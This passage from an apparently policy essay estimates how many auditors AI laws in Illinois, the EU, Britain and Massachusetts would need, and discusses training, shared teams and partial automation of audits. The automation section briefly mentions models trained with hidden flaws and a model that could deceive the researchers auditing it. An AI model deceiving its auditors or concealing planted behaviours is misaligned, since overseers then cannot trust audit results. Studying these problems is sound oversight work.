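| One $1 million AAL-2 audit a year for the same eight | 8 | 500 | 20 |
| An AAL-1 audit for each of six major releases a year by the same eight | 48 | 150–300 | 36–72 |
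| Six evaluators embedded at each of the eight all year | Continuous | Not applicable | 48 |

Bias audits need more people than any of the other audits, except perhaps audits of every major release, but they are the easiest to staff. The work is routine, and Britain alone has 12,500 assurance workers, which suggests that a city could find 50 people to do it.

The AI Act creates less work for outside auditors than its size suggests. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own systems, so a thousand new hiring tools would need no notified body. The July regulation also clarifies that a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need one. The manufacturer may still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own law allows it.

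Medical devices will create more work. Suppose 1,000 devices contain high-risk AI and each needs 20 extra auditor-days before August 2028. That is 20,000 days, or a year's work for 100 people, about two for each of the 50 or so notified bodies. If each device needed 60 extra days, each body would need about six people. Medical device certificates last up to five years, so the load would drop after the first wave, and notified bodies may hesitate to hire permanent staff for temporary work. If many manufacturers apply in the last few months, there will be a queue even if there are enough auditors in total.

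### Whether a handful of developers can cause a shortage

The estimates for frontier developers support the view that the shortage is exaggerated. Illinois will probably require audits of fewer than ten companies at first, and checking their records against their own published promises may need only a dozen or two people a year. Brundage and colleagues also think outside organisations could audit most developers at the lower assurance levels. They doubt only that the field could immediately provide the highest levels for every developer.

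The yearly average, however, doesn't show how many testers are needed in the busiest weeks. Suppose three developers each plan to release a model in the same fortnight, and each model needs three testers for each of four risks. The work would take 36 people for two weeks, one more than METR's entire staff, even though it averages less than two full-time jobs over a year. Developers could spread the work out by giving testers access earlier, but they often finish a model shortly before they release it.

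Audits under different laws may also require the same specialists. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts proposal that would give independent verification organizations advance access to models and the power to question companies. Irwin concludes that too few people have the right skills to staff a regime that strong, and that training more may take longer than many supporters realise. If Massachusetts, Illinois, California and the federal government each required a separate 300-day audit of each of eight developers, they would need 48 auditors instead of 12. A single audit that all four accepted would avoid most of the duplication, but the laws would have to require roughly the same evidence.

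Illinois can probably find enough people for its compliance audits, but providing embedded evaluators and testing every major release could occupy a large share of the few hundred specialists, many of whom already have other work.

### Training, academics and shared teams

Britain plans to build an AI assurance profession in stages. In its roadmap, the government promises a consortium of professional and standards bodies, which will write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year and help develop a framework of the skills that assurance work needs. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The government prefers this to accrediting firms for now because firms' services vary so much. A separate fund will support new assurance methods for highly capable AI. It is worth £11 million, roughly the cost of 35 specialists for one year at $400,000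 each, and the first applications are due in spring 2026.

A certificate can prove that someone knows the basics, but new auditors also need practice under experienced ones, which limits how fast the field can grow. Suppose 50 experienced evaluators each train two people over two years. The field then has 150 evaluators, but if a third of them leave for developers, it has only doubled instead of tripling. Keeping trained people may therefore be as valuable as recruiting new ones. Cooling-off rules could help, though they might also discourage people from joining.

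Academics could add some capacity quickly. If 100 researchers and graduate students each worked one day a week for 40 weeks, they would provide 4,000 auditor-days, equal to 20 full-time auditors. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the field can quickly find enough disinterested auditors without them. But doctoral students who hope to work for a developer have a reason to go easy on it, and professors who are teaching can't free up two weeks for a test at short notice. Part-time academics are better suited to designing tests in advance and checking other auditors' analysis than to urgent work before a release.

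Joint teams would make better use of rare specialists. An accounting firm could check records and interview managers, while biologists and security researchers from smaller organisations ran only the tests that needed their expertise. A biologist might work for just 20 days of a 300-day audit. But Brundage and colleagues warn that accountability can become diluted when several organisations share an audit. The accounting firm might assume that the biologists had tested the right version of the model, while the biologists assumed that the firm had checked this. A lead auditor who signs the report, as Illinois requires, should have to confirm such details.

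Public money can pay for training, computing power and better salaries. An industry levy would not have to be large. Another 35 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $14 million a year, or under $2 million for each of eight developers. Barnes's account suggests that money alone would not produce specialists quickly. Money would probably help more over several years, by paying for doctoral places and junior posts, than in the months before an audit deadline.

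### Letting AI do some of the auditing

AI systems can already read records much faster than people, so automation may be the quickest way to increase auditing capacity. Brundage and colleagues expect frontier auditing to depend heavily on automation, because the field has to grow much faster than financial auditing did.

The savings depend on which parts of the audit AI can do. Suppose a 60-day audit consists of 30 days of reading, 15 days of interviews and 15 days of judgement and writing. If AI does 90% of the reading, the audit still takes 33 days. The 1,000 yearly audits in the earlier example would then need 165 auditors instead of 300. Even if AI did all the reading, they would need 150, unless it also did some of the interviews or the judgement.

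Evidence on the reliability of AI auditing agents is mixed. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent correctly identified the hidden flaw in a specially trained model in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Models have improved much since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. But the auditing agent in the 2026 *AuditBench* experiment missed many of the planted behaviours. An auditor could use such an agent to find problems, since a person can check each problem it reports, but should not rely on it to show that there are none.

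Using AI models as auditors also raises a problem of independence. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. Ottenheimer points out that METR admits in its own report that the researchers could not reliably guard against deception by that model. An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing answers from different developers' models, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

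Auditors can measure how much an AI reader misses by checking a random sample of the records it passed as clean. If they read 300 and find no serious problem, the 3/n bound on the rate of serious problems is 1%, so a million such records could still include up to 10,000 with a serious problem. Auditors could also hide invented breaches among the records and count how many the AI found, provided the invented breaches resembled real ones.

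### Figures that would settle the question

Legislators could learn much more about the shortage from a few figures that auditors and developers already have or could easily record. The most useful is the time between a developer's first request and the day a qualified team starts work. Long waits would be strong evidence of a shortage, especially if developers had offered good access and fair terms. Because weak auditors are often available immediately, short waits would be less conclusive, and someone would also have to check the quality of a sample of the work.

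Auditors should report how many days each type of specialist spent on an audit, and how many jobs they refused because of a lack of staff, a conflict of interest or the terms. A total for the whole field could hide a serious gap, such as having two hundred people who can review documents but no independent biologist. In Europe, the Commission could publish its list of notified bodies alongside the number of applications and certificates, and the waiting time in months, for each type of AI system. For medical devices, it began to collect good figures of this kind only once the backlog was serious.
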